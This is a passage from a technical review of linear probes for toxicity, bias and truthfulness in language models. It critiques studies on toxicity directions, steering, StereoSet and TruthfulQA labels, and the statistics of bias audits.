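Probes might also flag harmless mentions of a group as toxic. Hartvigsen and colleagues describe this mistake in complete classifiers, so their results don't show how often a linear probe makes it. Researchers could measure this by running a trained probe on harmless sentences about each group and counting how many it flags.

### Toxicity directions and abusive words

Early work on toxicity directions used abusive language instead of implied hostility. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, studied BERT, an older language model that reads a whole sentence at once. They looked for a small set of directions that together account for toxicity:

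1. Take a toxic sentence, such as one that calls someone an idiot.
2. Replace words with a blank, starting with the word that contributes most to a classifier's toxicity score, until the classifier puts the probability of toxicity below 25%.
3. Subtract BERT's vector for the blanked sentence from its vector for the original.
4. Repeat this for thousands of sentences, find the directions along which the differences vary most, and keep seven of them.

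To remove these directions v₁, …, v₇ from a sentence vector w, Wang and colleagues computed w − Σ(w·vₖ)vₖ. They tested the modified vectors with linear classifiers trained on unmodified BERT vectors. On 1,000 toxic and 1,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments, accuracy fell from 87% to 56%. Removing directions found in one dataset also impaired classifiers for other datasets. After they removed the directions derived from Wikipedia comments, a classifier for comments on news articles recognised only 3 of 1,000 toxic comments.

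This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers didn't train new classifiers on the modified vectors. Accuracy fell towards 50% because the old classifiers classified almost every comment as non-toxic. Shifting all the vectors towards the non-toxic side would have the same effect, even if toxic and non-toxic comments stayed just as far apart. One of their results suggests that such shifts happen. When they removed a single direction that they had not selected for the subspace, the number of Wikipedia comments classified as toxic rose from about 1,000 to 1,978. The method also ties the directions to particular words, since each pair differs only in the words the researchers blanked out.

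Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar link to words in GPT-2 medium. They trained a probe on the last layer's activations, averaged over all tokens, using 90% of a set of 561,808 internet comments. It classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly. How good this is depends on the share of toxic comments. If 90% were harmless, a probe that called every comment harmless would score 90%.

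To see what the probe had learned, Lee and colleagues compared its weight vector with the vectors that GPT-2 uses to score each possible next token. The closest tokens were nearly all swear words and vulgar insults. They then looked for the source of this direction inside the model. Each feed-forward network adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the residual stream,

Σ σ(x·kᵢ)vᵢ,

where x is the incoming activation, kᵢ determines when the vector vᵢ is active, and σ is a nonlinear function. They selected the 128 vectors vᵢ most similar to the probe direction. Some of these promote swear words, while others promote words such as "arrogant" and "hypocritical", or sexual terms. When the researchers broke the set down into its main directions, one of them consisted largely of sexual words about women. The probe's "toxicity" is therefore a mixture of swearing, insults and sexual content, which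 has little in common with the polite hostility in ToxiGen.

Subtracting the probe direction from the last layer while GPT-2 wrote text reduced its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic responses. The scores came from Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.6. At the last layer, the drop in toxicity follows almost directly from which tokens are nearest to the probe direction. GPT-2 scores a token by comparing the token's vector with the final activation, so subtracting a direction close to the swear words makes them less likely. In one example, subtracting one of the toxic feed-forward vectors led GPT-2 to continue "Holy" with "Cow" instead of a swear word. These results show that the subtraction changes GPT-2's vocabulary, but they don't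 show that it controls whether the text is hostile.

Lee and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to prefer non-toxic continuations, which lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. The training hardly changed the toxic vectors. Small changes throughout the network shifted the activations so that they triggered these vectors less. The model could therefore still produce toxic text, but did so less often.

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found the same reliance on words in a newer model, Gemma-2-2B. They replaced the model's feed-forward networks with approximations built from features that respond to recognisable kinds of text, which let them trace how much each feature contributed to a toxicity probe's score. Two features in the first layer carried most of the signal, even though the researchers had chosen paired texts so that the probe would not depend on keywords.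 One feature, which was active in about half of the prompts, responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other responds to strong swear words and slurs. Pairing the texts doesn't remove this cue because a polite rewrite of a toxic sentence usually drops the rude words.

Palit and colleagues also found features for neutral, analytic or factual writing that lowered the toxicity score. They trained their probe on different texts, but the result supports the suspicion about ToxiGen, where the harmless statements may sound more like news articles.

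### Does toxic training data make toxicity easier to detect?

Developers often remove toxic text from pre-training data so that the model won't imitate it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also makes toxicity harder for the model to represent, and therefore harder to suppress later.

The researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the data, in steps of 5 percentage points, and they trained two models for each mixture. Because the amount of web text stayed the same, models with more 4chan data also saw more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion.

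Li and colleagues then probed the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. OLMo-1B has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads. For each head, they trained a probe on its last-token output for 8,960 ToxiGen texts with human toxicity labels, and held out a fifth of the texts for validation.

The average accuracy across heads was higher in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the one with none (p = 0.0002). The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 for the difference without stating a unit, but the unit must be percentage points because accuracies written as fractions can't differ by more than 1. The gain is therefore about 0.9 percentage points.

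The two statistics are inconsistent if they come from an ordinary t-test across 384 heads, because an interval that narrow would imply a far smaller p-value. The more basic problem is treating the heads as the sample, since heads in the same model share their training. However many heads are tested, it would take more training runs to show that another pair of models would differ in the same way.

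A few heads could improve a lot even if the average gain is small, since many heads may have nothing to do with toxicity. Li and colleagues found more heads with high accuracy in the 4chan model. They consider this more important than the average because their steering method changes only the most accurate heads.

They also trained probes on internet comments and, for each model, listed the 50 tokens closest to the best probe's direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained without 4chan data and 11 for the model trained with it. This difference could be due to chance, and most of the tokens in both lists have no obvious connection to toxicity. Both lists also include ordinary group names, such as "Gay" in one and "Jews" in the other. If the probes also respond to these words when they appear in a text, they would give harmless sentences about these groups higher toxicity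 scores.

### Entanglement and steering

Li and colleagues explain their results with the idea of entanglement. A model has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature,

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. Three directions in a plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, each have an entanglement of 0.5. If they move to 0, 80 and 100 degrees, the first drops to 0.17 but the other two rise to 0.94.

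They measured this in a tiny transformer that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. When four of the features were rare in the training data, they were more entangled than the rest. As they added examples of these features, the entanglement fell towards the average for the others. By analogy, a model that sees little toxic text might represent toxicity along a direction that overlaps heavily with unrelated concepts.

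But Li and colleagues didn't measure entanglement in the OLMo models. Higher probe accuracy doesn't imply less entanglement, because a probe's weights can cancel out an overlapping feature. The steering results are more relevant, since pushing activations along an entangled direction should also disturb other concepts and make the model worse at predicting text.

To steer the models, they shifted the outputs of 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is the Perspective API score, from 0 to 100, of the model's responses to prompts from ToxiGen or Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence beginnings. Loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

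| Training data | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

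Without steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it becomes less toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss. Stronger steering raises the 4chan model's loss more, so the fairest comparison is between the 4chan model with medium steering (loss 2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (loss 2.88). The 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 compared with 19.8, but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts. This difference between the prompt sets may arise because the head probes were also trained on ToxiGen texts.

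With more than 10% 4chan data, toxicity under steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the clean model. Li and colleagues chose the 10% model for the comparison because it had done best under steering, so the results look somewhat better than they would for a mixture chosen in advance.

The benefit of the 4chan data varied across other methods. Training the models to prefer better responses reduced toxicity on ToxiGen to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the 10% model. With ordinary fine-tuning on example responses, the 4chan data made little difference, and the scores were 39.3 and 37.6. The researchers also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model, a gap that could be due to chance with so few prompts.

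The steering results are good evidence that some toxic training data can make a small model easier to detoxify. The probe results suggest that individual heads separate ToxiGen's classes slightly better with this data, but they don't show that the model understands toxicity better. Some of the gain could come from the extra training text or from familiarity with forum language, since the examples used to generate ToxiGen's toxic statements came from hate forums and Reddit.

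### Do the results hold across layers, models and datasets?

The best layer for a toxicity probe depends on the measure. Qian and colleagues found the highest accuracy in the middle layers of Amber. In Gemma-2-2B, Palit and colleagues found that the probe's score for toxic texts rose most steeply at layer 22, near the end of the network, even though the features for insults and swear words were already active in the first layer. These findings don't conflict, because a score can grow as the activations get larger without any change in accuracy.

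The best place to subtract a toxicity direction also varies between models. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) compares different points in each layer. In GPT-2, subtracting the direction at the input to the attention step worked best, but this had almost no effect in a model with 8 billion parameters. The best point in the larger model was the output of the feed-forward network, where subtracting the direction removed 34% of the toxicity.

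Probes can also lose accuracy when tested on a different dataset. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for many kinds of harmful content, a broader category than toxicity. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on test data similar to the training set but only 65% on data from elsewhere. The directions Wang and colleagues found in BERT transferred better, but all three of their datasets contained openly abusive language, and they had removed toxic examples that a classifier was unsure about.

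It is also unclear whether probes for implied hostility transfer to other languages and countries. ToxiGen is entirely in English and covers 13 groups that face discrimination in the United States. A probe that separates ToxiGen's classes well may have learned stereotypes specific to American English and could miss hostility towards a caste in India or a regional minority in Europe.

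## What does a probe pick up when it separates biased from fair text?

"Biased" can describe a text or the model that reads it. Some probes in this area predict which group a text mentions, and others predict whether the text states a stereotype. Neither kind measures whether the model treats groups differently, which is usually what people want to know when they ask if a model is biased.

### Three targets

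The invented examples below show what would count as a contrast for each target.

| Target | One side | Other side | What determines the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group mentioned | "The man works as a nurse." | "The woman works as a nurse." | A word in the text |
| Stereotype stated | "The engineer came in. He was awkward and had no friends." | "The engineer came in. He was funny and knew everyone." | People's judgment of the text |
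| Model's treatment of groups | A job application signed "Daniel" | The same application signed "Danielle" | The ratings the model gives the two applications |

A model needs to represent which group a sentence mentions to write ordinary English. After "The woman picked up", the word "her" is more likely than "his", so a model that couldn't tell the two sentences about nurses apart would make obvious mistakes. A model can also recognise stereotypes and still behave fairly. One that removes stereotypes from a forum has to recognise them, and a probe might score as well on it as on a model that repeats them.

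A model needs some information about a group to treat it unequally. If it rates Daniel's application higher than Danielle's, the two applications must produce different activations somewhere. But that difference doesn't necessarily affect the rating, so researchers also have to compare the model's outputs or intervene on the gender direction.

Probes come closer to this target when their labels come from the model's own choices. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, trained probes to predict which of two words a model prefers, in order to detect preferences that the model declines to state. Their probe follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores. It gives each word a score w·h and predicts that the model prefers word A to word B with probability

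1/(1 + exp(−(w·h_A − w·h_B))).

Scores of 1.5 and 0.5, for example, give a probability of 73% for the first word. Tang and colleagues validated the probe on three preference tasks in thirteen models, where it did better than an older test based on associations between word vectors. A preference between two words is a fact about the model rather than the text, though it doesn't show how the model would rate a job application.

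### How StereoSet became a two-class dataset

The fairness pair in Qian and colleagues' study belongs to the middle row of the table. They used the part of StereoSet in which each item has a context sentence and three possible continuations. For the context "The engineer came in", these could be:

- **Stereotypical:** "He was awkward and had no friends."
- **Anti-stereotypical:** "He was funny and knew everyone."
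- **Unrelated:** "The lake freezes every winter."

Moin Nadeem, Anna Bethke and Siva Reddy created StereoSet to test models' preferences. They measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical continuation of a context than to the anti-stereotypical one, and used an unrelated continuation to check that the model prefers text that makes sense. Qian and colleagues joined each of these continuations to its context and labelled the result according to whether it contained a stereotype, so their probe measures a property of the text rather than the model's preference.

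Each context appears with all three continuations, so a word such as "engineer" does little to predict the label. A probe therefore can't score well just by recognising which group the text is about.

The unrelated continuations make it harder to tell what the probe picks up. Qian and colleagues describe the two classes as stereotypical and benign statements, but they don't report, in the paper or in their code's documentation, whether "benign" includes unrelated continuations. Each item supplies one stereotypical text and two others, yet the classes are balanced, so they can't have kept every text exactly once. If they dropped all the unrelated continuations, the probe had to separate stereotypes from anti-stereotypes. If they instead dropped half of the non-stereotypical texts at random, about half of the "fair" class would be incoherent.

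Suppose that a test set of this mixed kind has 100 stereotypical texts, 50 anti-stereotypical ones and 50 unrelated ones. Now take a probe that detects only whether the second sentence follows sensibly from the first. It calls the 50 unrelated texts fair and the other 150 biased:

| Type of text | Number | Probe's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 100 | Biased | 100 |
| Anti-stereotypical | 50 | Biased | 0 |
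| Unrelated | 50 | Fair | 50 |

The probe gets 150 of the 200 texts right, or 75%, without any information about stereotypes.

Higher scores would also be hard to interpret. A probe with 85% accuracy on this test set classifies 170 texts correctly. If those include all 50 unrelated texts, the other 120 come from the 150 stereotypical and anti-stereotypical texts. The probe could be right on all 100 stereotypical texts but only 20 of the 50 anti-stereotypical ones, for an average accuracy of 70% across the two types. It could also be right on 70 stereotypical texts and all 50 anti-stereotypical ones, for an average of 85%. Reporting accuracy separately for the three types of text would distinguish these cases.

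Even without the unrelated texts, a probe could use other cues. Many stereotypes are unflattering, so a probe for negative descriptions would do better than chance. If some writers produced anti-stereotypes by denying the stereotype, as in "He was not awkward", the word "not" would be another cue.

StereoSet's labels may also fail to capture stereotyping. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined StereoSet and three other benchmarks built from contrasting sentences. They found that the benchmarks often lack a clear account of what they measure and rely on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. Some items don't express a meaningful stereotype, and some contrasts change more than the feature they are supposed to test. The researchers also found it unclear whether an "anti-stereotype" should assert the opposite of the stereotype or merely avoid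 asserting it. Their concern was benchmark scores, but probes trained on StereoSet use the same labels, so a probe that accurately predicts a doubtful label has probably found some regularity in how people wrote the sentences.

Qian and colleagues also asked AmberChat, the chat version of Amber, two-choice questions based on StereoSet. It answered 54% correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. This tests whether the model can pick the right answer when prompted, so like the probe, it doesn't measure how the model treats people from different groups.

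### Probes that predict the group mentioned

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied probes for gender, race, religion and age. They call these "bias probes", but the probes predict which group a text mentions, so the results belong to the first row of the table of targets. They tested six models, namely BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2.

They took 340 sentence contexts, such as "The ___ works as a nurse", and filled each with two contrasting markers, which are words or phrases that name or imply a group. Examples are "man" and "woman", "White person" and "Black person", "Christian colleague" and "Muslim colleague", and "young employee" and "elderly employee". This gave 340 minimal pairs per dimension, or 680 sentences. For comparison, they filled the same contexts with "person" or "individual" to make 680 neutral sentences.

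Hai and Li averaged the activations of all tokens at a middle layer and trained logistic regression probes on the averages. For cross-validation, they divided the texts into five parts and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four. They kept sentences with the same context in the same part.

When every text had a marker, the AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and dimension. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 on datasets of 300 texts in which only 30% had a marker and the other 70% were neutral sentences with random labels.

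The perfect scores are unsurprising. In the religion dataset, every text on one side contains "Christian" and every text on the other contains "Muslim", so a word search would also score 1.000. The probe's score shows only that the average activation linearly encodes which word the text contains. Hai and Li caution that detecting markers is evidence about representations, not about harm.

A perfect AUC also hides how far apart the classes are. Hai and Li measured this with the separation s, the distance between the class means along the best direction, in units of the standard deviation within each class:

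s² = dᵀΣ⁻¹d,

where d is the difference of means and Σ the covariance within each class. If the two classes' scores average 5 and 1 with a standard deviation of 2, then s = 2. The measured separations ranged from 8 for gender in Qwen to 40 for age in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. All of them produce an AUC of 1.000.

Gender has the lowest separation in all six models, but this may be due to the choice of markers. The gender dataset uses eight word pairs, including "father" and "mother" and "uncle" and "aunt". The race dataset always contrasts "White" with "Black", and the religion and age datasets also use one pair of adjectives each. Using the same two words every time should produce tighter clusters, whatever the model associates with the groups, so the separations are not a reliable measure of the amount of bias.

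### Why the score falls when fewer texts have markers

Hai and Li define purity, α, as the fraction of texts with a marker. They derive a formula, the purity law, for the highest AUC that any linear probe can reach at a given purity and separation.

The AUC compares the scores of a random text from each class. Suppose that these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each kind of text. Marked texts average s/2 in class 1 and −s/2 in class 0, and neutral texts average 0 in both. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of √2. There are three cases:

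1. Both texts have markers, with probability α². Their average scores differ by s, so the class 1 text scores higher with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.
2. Exactly one has a marker, with probability 2α(1 − α). The averages differ by only s/2, so the probability is Φ(s/(2√2)).
3. Neither has a marker, with probability (1 − α)². The class 1 text scores higher half of the time.

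Adding these up gives

AUC(α) = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

When s is large, both values of Φ are almost 1. At a purity of 0.3, the formula then gives

0.09 × 1 + 0.42 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.755.

For gender in GPT-2 Small, where the measured separation is 10.4, the actual AUC was 0.699. The remaining gap of 0.056 arises because the formula assumes the best possible direction, while the probe had to estimate one from limited data. With 300 texts and five-fold cross-validation, each probe trained on 240 texts, of which about 72 had markers. The other 168 had random labels, which the probe could also fit because it had 768 dimensions. Fitting them pulled its direction away from the best one.

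The fall from 1.000 to about 0.7 is therefore mostly a result of the random labels. Even a person who recognised every marker would average only 0.755, because the texts without markers are labelled at random. Most ordinary sentences don't mention a demographic group, which supports Hai and Li's description of the 30% condition as realistic, but in an ordinary corpus those sentences would usually have no gender label. Reporting the AUC for marked texts alone would show how much of the fall comes from a worse probe and how much from the random labels.

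Hai and Li also used the law to predict the AUC at nine levels of purity, measuring the separation once for each model and dimension. The median of the average errors was 0.015, and the largest was 0.048, for gender in BERT. The fit is good, but it barely tests how the AUC depends on the separation s. When s is above 6.6, the formula stays within 0.005 of 1/2 + α(2 − α)/2, which depends only on the purity α. All 24 measured separations were above 8, so the predictions came almost entirely from the purity levels, which Hai and Li chose themselves.

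The trained probes came closer to the ceiling when the separation was larger. At 30% purity, the rank correlation between separation and AUC was 0.85 across the 24 combinations. This makes sense because a large gap between the marked texts is easier to find when the other texts are labelled at random.

More flexible classifiers don't help. Under the assumptions of the purity law, the same ceiling applies to every classifier, linear or not. Hai and Li tried a small neural network and a support vector machine with curved boundaries, and with 300 texts both usually did worse than the linear probe. The median difference in AUC was 0.015 for the network and 0.068 for the support vector machine.

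They also describe a limit specific to linear probes. If activations lie on a curved surface such as a sphere, the straight-line distance between two classes can't exceed the sphere's diameter, however far apart they are along the surface. Their formula for this effect matched simulated data, but they didn't measure all of its inputs in language models, so it doesn't explain any of the scores above.

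### How many texts does a bias audit need?

If an auditor trains a probe on a model and finds an AUC close to 0.5, the model may not encode gender, or the auditor may have tested too few texts or too few with markers. The auditor can use Hai and Li's sample-size rule to tell when an inadequate sample is a serious possibility.

The AUC on a finite test set varies by chance. If the scores have nothing to do with the labels and the two classes are equally large, its standard deviation on n texts is about 1/√(3n), or 0.058 for 100 texts. A one-sided test at the 5% level counts the signal as detected if the AUC exceeds 0.5 by 1.645 standard deviations. To detect a real signal 80% of the time, the expected AUC has to be another 0.842 standard deviations higher. The condition is therefore

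AUC(α) − 0.5 ≥ (1.645 + 0.842)/√(3n).

Take a separation of 1 and a purity of 0.3. Φ(1/√2) is 0.760 and Φ(1/(2√2)) is 0.638, so the purity law gives

0.09 × 0.760 + 0.42 × 0.638 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.581.

The condition then requires about 310 held-out texts. Hai and Li also give a simpler approximation for weak signals,

n ≈ (2.05 × (1.645 + 0.842)/(sα))²,

which comes to about 290 texts. It is slightly too low because it treats the expected AUC as rising in a straight line with both purity and separation.

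With only 100 texts, the AUC would have to exceed 0.595 to count as a detection, but the expected AUC is 0.581, so the auditor would miss the signal about 60% of the time. The table applies the same condition to other cases.

| Purity | Expected AUC, separation 1 | Texts needed | Expected AUC, very large separation | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.760 | About 30 | 1.000 | Fewer than 10 |
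| 30% | 0.581 | About 310 | 0.755 | About 32 |
| 10% | 0.527 | About 2,730 | 0.595 | About 230 |

When the signal is weak, cutting the share of texts that have markers to a third multiplies the number of texts needed by about nine. An auditor who collects ordinary text without checking how much of it has markers could therefore end up with far too little.

These figures are minimums because they assume the best possible probe and count only the test texts. In simulations with a known separation, Hai and Li found that trained probes needed two to two and a half times the purity that the formula requires for a 50% chance of detection. Since the number of texts depends on the square of the purity, this corresponds to roughly four to six times as many texts.

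In cross-validation, the probes for different parts of the data share most of their training texts, so the combined AUC varies more than it would on one separate test set. Hai and Li therefore multiply the standard deviation by 1.4, which roughly doubles the number of texts needed. They also tested repeating the cross-validation with five random splits and treating the results as five independent experiments. On pure noise, this procedure produced a false positive 22–37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

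Hai and Li recommend calling a null result "underpowered" when the audit has too few texts, instead of calling the model unbiased. This is sensible, but even with enough texts, a null result would show only that a linear probe finds no trace of the group above a certain size at the chosen layer. The model could still treat groups differently by using information that is non-linear or appears at another layer.

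### Are sentences without markers really neutral?

The purity law assumes that the marked texts in the two classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, with the neutral texts in a third such cloud halfway between them. The neutral cloud doesn't have to be exactly halfway, and in 22 of the 24 combinations its average was at least between the two class averages. For religion in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, it was slightly beyond one of them. Along this direction, these two models placed sentences about an unspecified person close to sentences about members of one particular religion.

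The assumption that neutral texts carry no information about the label is more doubtful. "The person works as a nurse" doesn't state anyone's gender, but most nurses are women, and a model could have learned that. Hai and Li tested for this with 160 neutral sentences about 16 occupations. According to US labour statistics, nine are male-dominated, such as mechanic, and seven are female-dominated, such as nurse. They checked whether the gender probes trained on sentences with markers scored the two groups of occupations differently. The AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 across the six models and was highest for Qwen.

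In the probe's training data, every occupation appeared equally often with a male and a female marker, so the probe couldn't have learned to associate occupations with gender from its labels. The association must come from the model's activations, where sentences about nurses lie closer to sentences about women.

But the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Hai and Li report p-values of at most 0.000024, but they treat the 160 sentences as independent, and ten sentences about nurses probably get similar scores. If each occupation counts only once, there are nine on one side and seven on the other, and the standard deviation of the AUC under chance is √(17/(12 × 9 × 7)), or 0.15. Qwen's AUC would then be 2.5 standard deviations above chance, and the lowest AUC only 1.25. More occupations would make the test much stronger.

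The association also isn't necessarily unfair, since a model that predicts text well will learn which occupations employ more women. The association becomes a problem if, for example, it leads the model to rate a male applicant for a nursing job lower, which the probe can't detect.

Hai and Li also trained new probes on the 160 neutral sentences to predict whether the occupation was male- or female-dominated. These probes scored an AUC of 1.000 in every model, and the researchers take this to mean that the activations fully encode occupational stereotypes. But each occupation appeared in five sentence frames, and the cross-validation kept sentences together only if they shared both occupation and frame, so "The person works as a nurse" could be in the test set while other sentences about nurses were in the training set. The probe could therefore have memorised which group each of the 16 occupations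 belonged to, and it might have scored just as well on an arbitrary division of the occupations.

Links between occupation and gender would also change the results on ordinary text. Hai and Li simulated this by making the labels of neutral sentences match the occupational stereotype 75% of the time. As they reduced the share of texts with markers, the AUC levelled off at 0.64–0.69 instead of falling to 0.5. So on a real corpus, a probe could predict the gender label from occupations alone, and counting markers would underestimate how much information the texts contain about that label.

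A probe can perform worse when its label is linked to another feature only in the training data. "Linear Probes for Opposing Trustworthiness Concepts in Language Models" tested this on one model, using training texts in which the gender label correlated with whether the sentence was about a profession or a personality trait, and test texts without this correlation. The AUC at 30% purity fell from 0.699 to 0.615 at the strongest correlation. Each level of correlation had only one random draw, so the size of the drop is uncertain. When every text had a marker, the AUC stayed at its ceiling, so an audit that used only marked texts wouldn't have revealed the problem.

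### Do the results depend on the templates and the layer?

Template sentences are much more regular than ordinary text. To test whether this regularity explained the perfect scores, Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the marked sentences and kept 208 pairs in which both paraphrases preserved their markers. In the three models they tested, the AUC stayed between 0.984 and 1.000, but the separations fell by about half or more. For gender in Qwen, the separation fell from 8.3 to 2.8. The formula for fully marked texts predicts an AUC of 0.977 at 2.8, close to the measured 0.984.

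The probes can therefore detect markers in less regular sentences, but the separations measured on templates are larger than should be expected on ordinary text. The paraphrases also kept the exact marker phrases, so they didn't test whether the probes can detect a group from a first name, a place of worship or a retirement party. All the sentences are in English. Each dimension has only two groups, so a probe that separates "Christian" from "Muslim" may not work on a sentence about a Hindu or an atheist.

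Hai and Li compared all layers only for GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. When every text contained a marker, the choice of layer made almost no difference. At 30% purity, the last layer was not the best in any of the eight combinations of model and dimension, and the best layer's AUC was 0.009 to 0.060 higher than the last layer's. In five of the eight, the best layer was the first or second. The smaller gains could be due to chance, since the highest of a dozen noisy scores will usually exceed the score of any one layer chosen in advance.

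These early peaks differ from the results for the StereoSet probes in Amber, which did best in the middle layers. One reason may be that the word "woman" identifies the group by itself, so the information is available as soon as the model processes the word, while recognising a stereotype requires combining the group with the claim made about it. Pooling could also explain the difference. Hai and Li averaged all tokens, so their probes' input included the marker's own activation even at the first layer, unlike the input to Qian and colleagues' last-token probes. Running both probes with both kinds of pooling on the same model would show whether stereotypes become readable later than group markers.

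## What does a probe pick up when it separates true from false statements?

A probe that separates true from false statements may be detecting truth, how often people make a claim, how confident the model is in it, or differences in wording between the true and false sentences. On simple factual sentences, some probes have passed tests where wording can't explain the result, such as classifying negated sentences about a new topic. Wording is a much more plausible alternative explanation for results on TruthfulQA, the dataset that Qian and colleagues used.

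Qian and colleagues call the true/false pair "reliability", but their labels cover only truthfulness. Reliability normally also includes calibration and consistency, which a probe for true and false statements doesn't test. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and a consistent one gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question.

### Truth, popularity and confidence

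The invented examples below show that whether a statement is true can fail to match how common it is in text or how confident a model is in it. The last column is a guess about a typical model.

| Statement | True? | Common in text? | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France." | Yes | Yes | High |
| "Paris is not in Australia." | Yes | No | High |
| "A goldfish forgets everything after three seconds." | No | Yes | Possibly high |
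| "37 × 46 = 1,702." | Yes | No | Low in a small model |

If a dataset contains only statements like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Australia", the true statements are also the common ones that the model is confident about, so a probe can't separate truth from commonness or model confidence.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to distinguish what is true from what is popularly believed. They wrote questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, tried many of them on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right. GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions with its best prompt, compared with 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones.

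This design makes the questions hard for a model to answer, but if the false answers are the popular ones, a probe can still score well by treating unpopular answers as true. Researchers could check for this by applying a probe trained on TruthfulQA to statements like "Paris is in France", where the popular claim is true. A probe that detects unpopularity would get most of them wrong.

Some evidence suggests that truth probes don't just measure the confidence a model expresses in its answers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes work by Kevin Liu and colleagues in which truth probes sometimes disagreed with the model's output. When the output was uncertain, the probes were often better calibrated.

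### How questions become labelled statements

Qian and colleagues join each question to each of its candidate answers and label each combination as correct or incorrect. In a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, one question asks for the smallest country with an area of at least one square mile. The correct answer is Nauru and the incorrect ones are Vatican City, Monaco and the United States, so the question produces one true statement and three false ones.

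Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a "true" label can go to an answer that states no fact, such as "I have no comment." Some labels are also wrong or debatable. An outside researcher who checked 100 questions disagreed with the labels on 7% of them, though Lin and colleagues suspect some of these disagreements were the checker's mistakes.

Another problem is how to divide the statements between training and test sets. *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations* (2025) describes a common procedure, which comes from Kenneth Li and colleagues' work on steering models towards truthful answers. The procedure produces 5,918 question–answer pairs, about seven per question, and keeps all the answers to a question in the same set, with 326 questions for training, 82 for validation and 407 for testing. Qian and colleagues cite the same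 work for their split and use the same proportions, but don't say whether they kept the answers to each question together. If they split the pairs at random, nearly every test answer would have another answer to the same question in the training set.

This kind of leak can raise or lower the score. Suppose the training set contains the false answer "For three seconds" and the test set contains "Only for a few seconds". The probe could classify the second correctly because it resembles the first. But if two similar answers have opposite labels, the resemblance pushes the probe toward the wrong label. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports an example from a different task, with data in nearly identical pairs that had opposite labels. A random split gave an accuracy of 24% at one layer, far below chance. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split gave 56%.

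### Can wording alone give the answers away?

People can do well on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version without knowing the facts or even reading the questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy with the questions hidden. The tree compared the options, for example ruling out answers that paraphrased one another. A linear probe can't use this method directly because it scores one answer at a time.

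TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has one correct and one incorrect answer per question. In *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, they explain that they chose incorrect answers of similar format and length to the correct ones where possible. But Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that each answer's wording still gave away a good deal. They described every answer by six features:

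- whether it opens with a negation;
- how many negations it contains;
- how much it hedges;
- how many words it has;
- how long its words are on average;
- how varied its vocabulary is.

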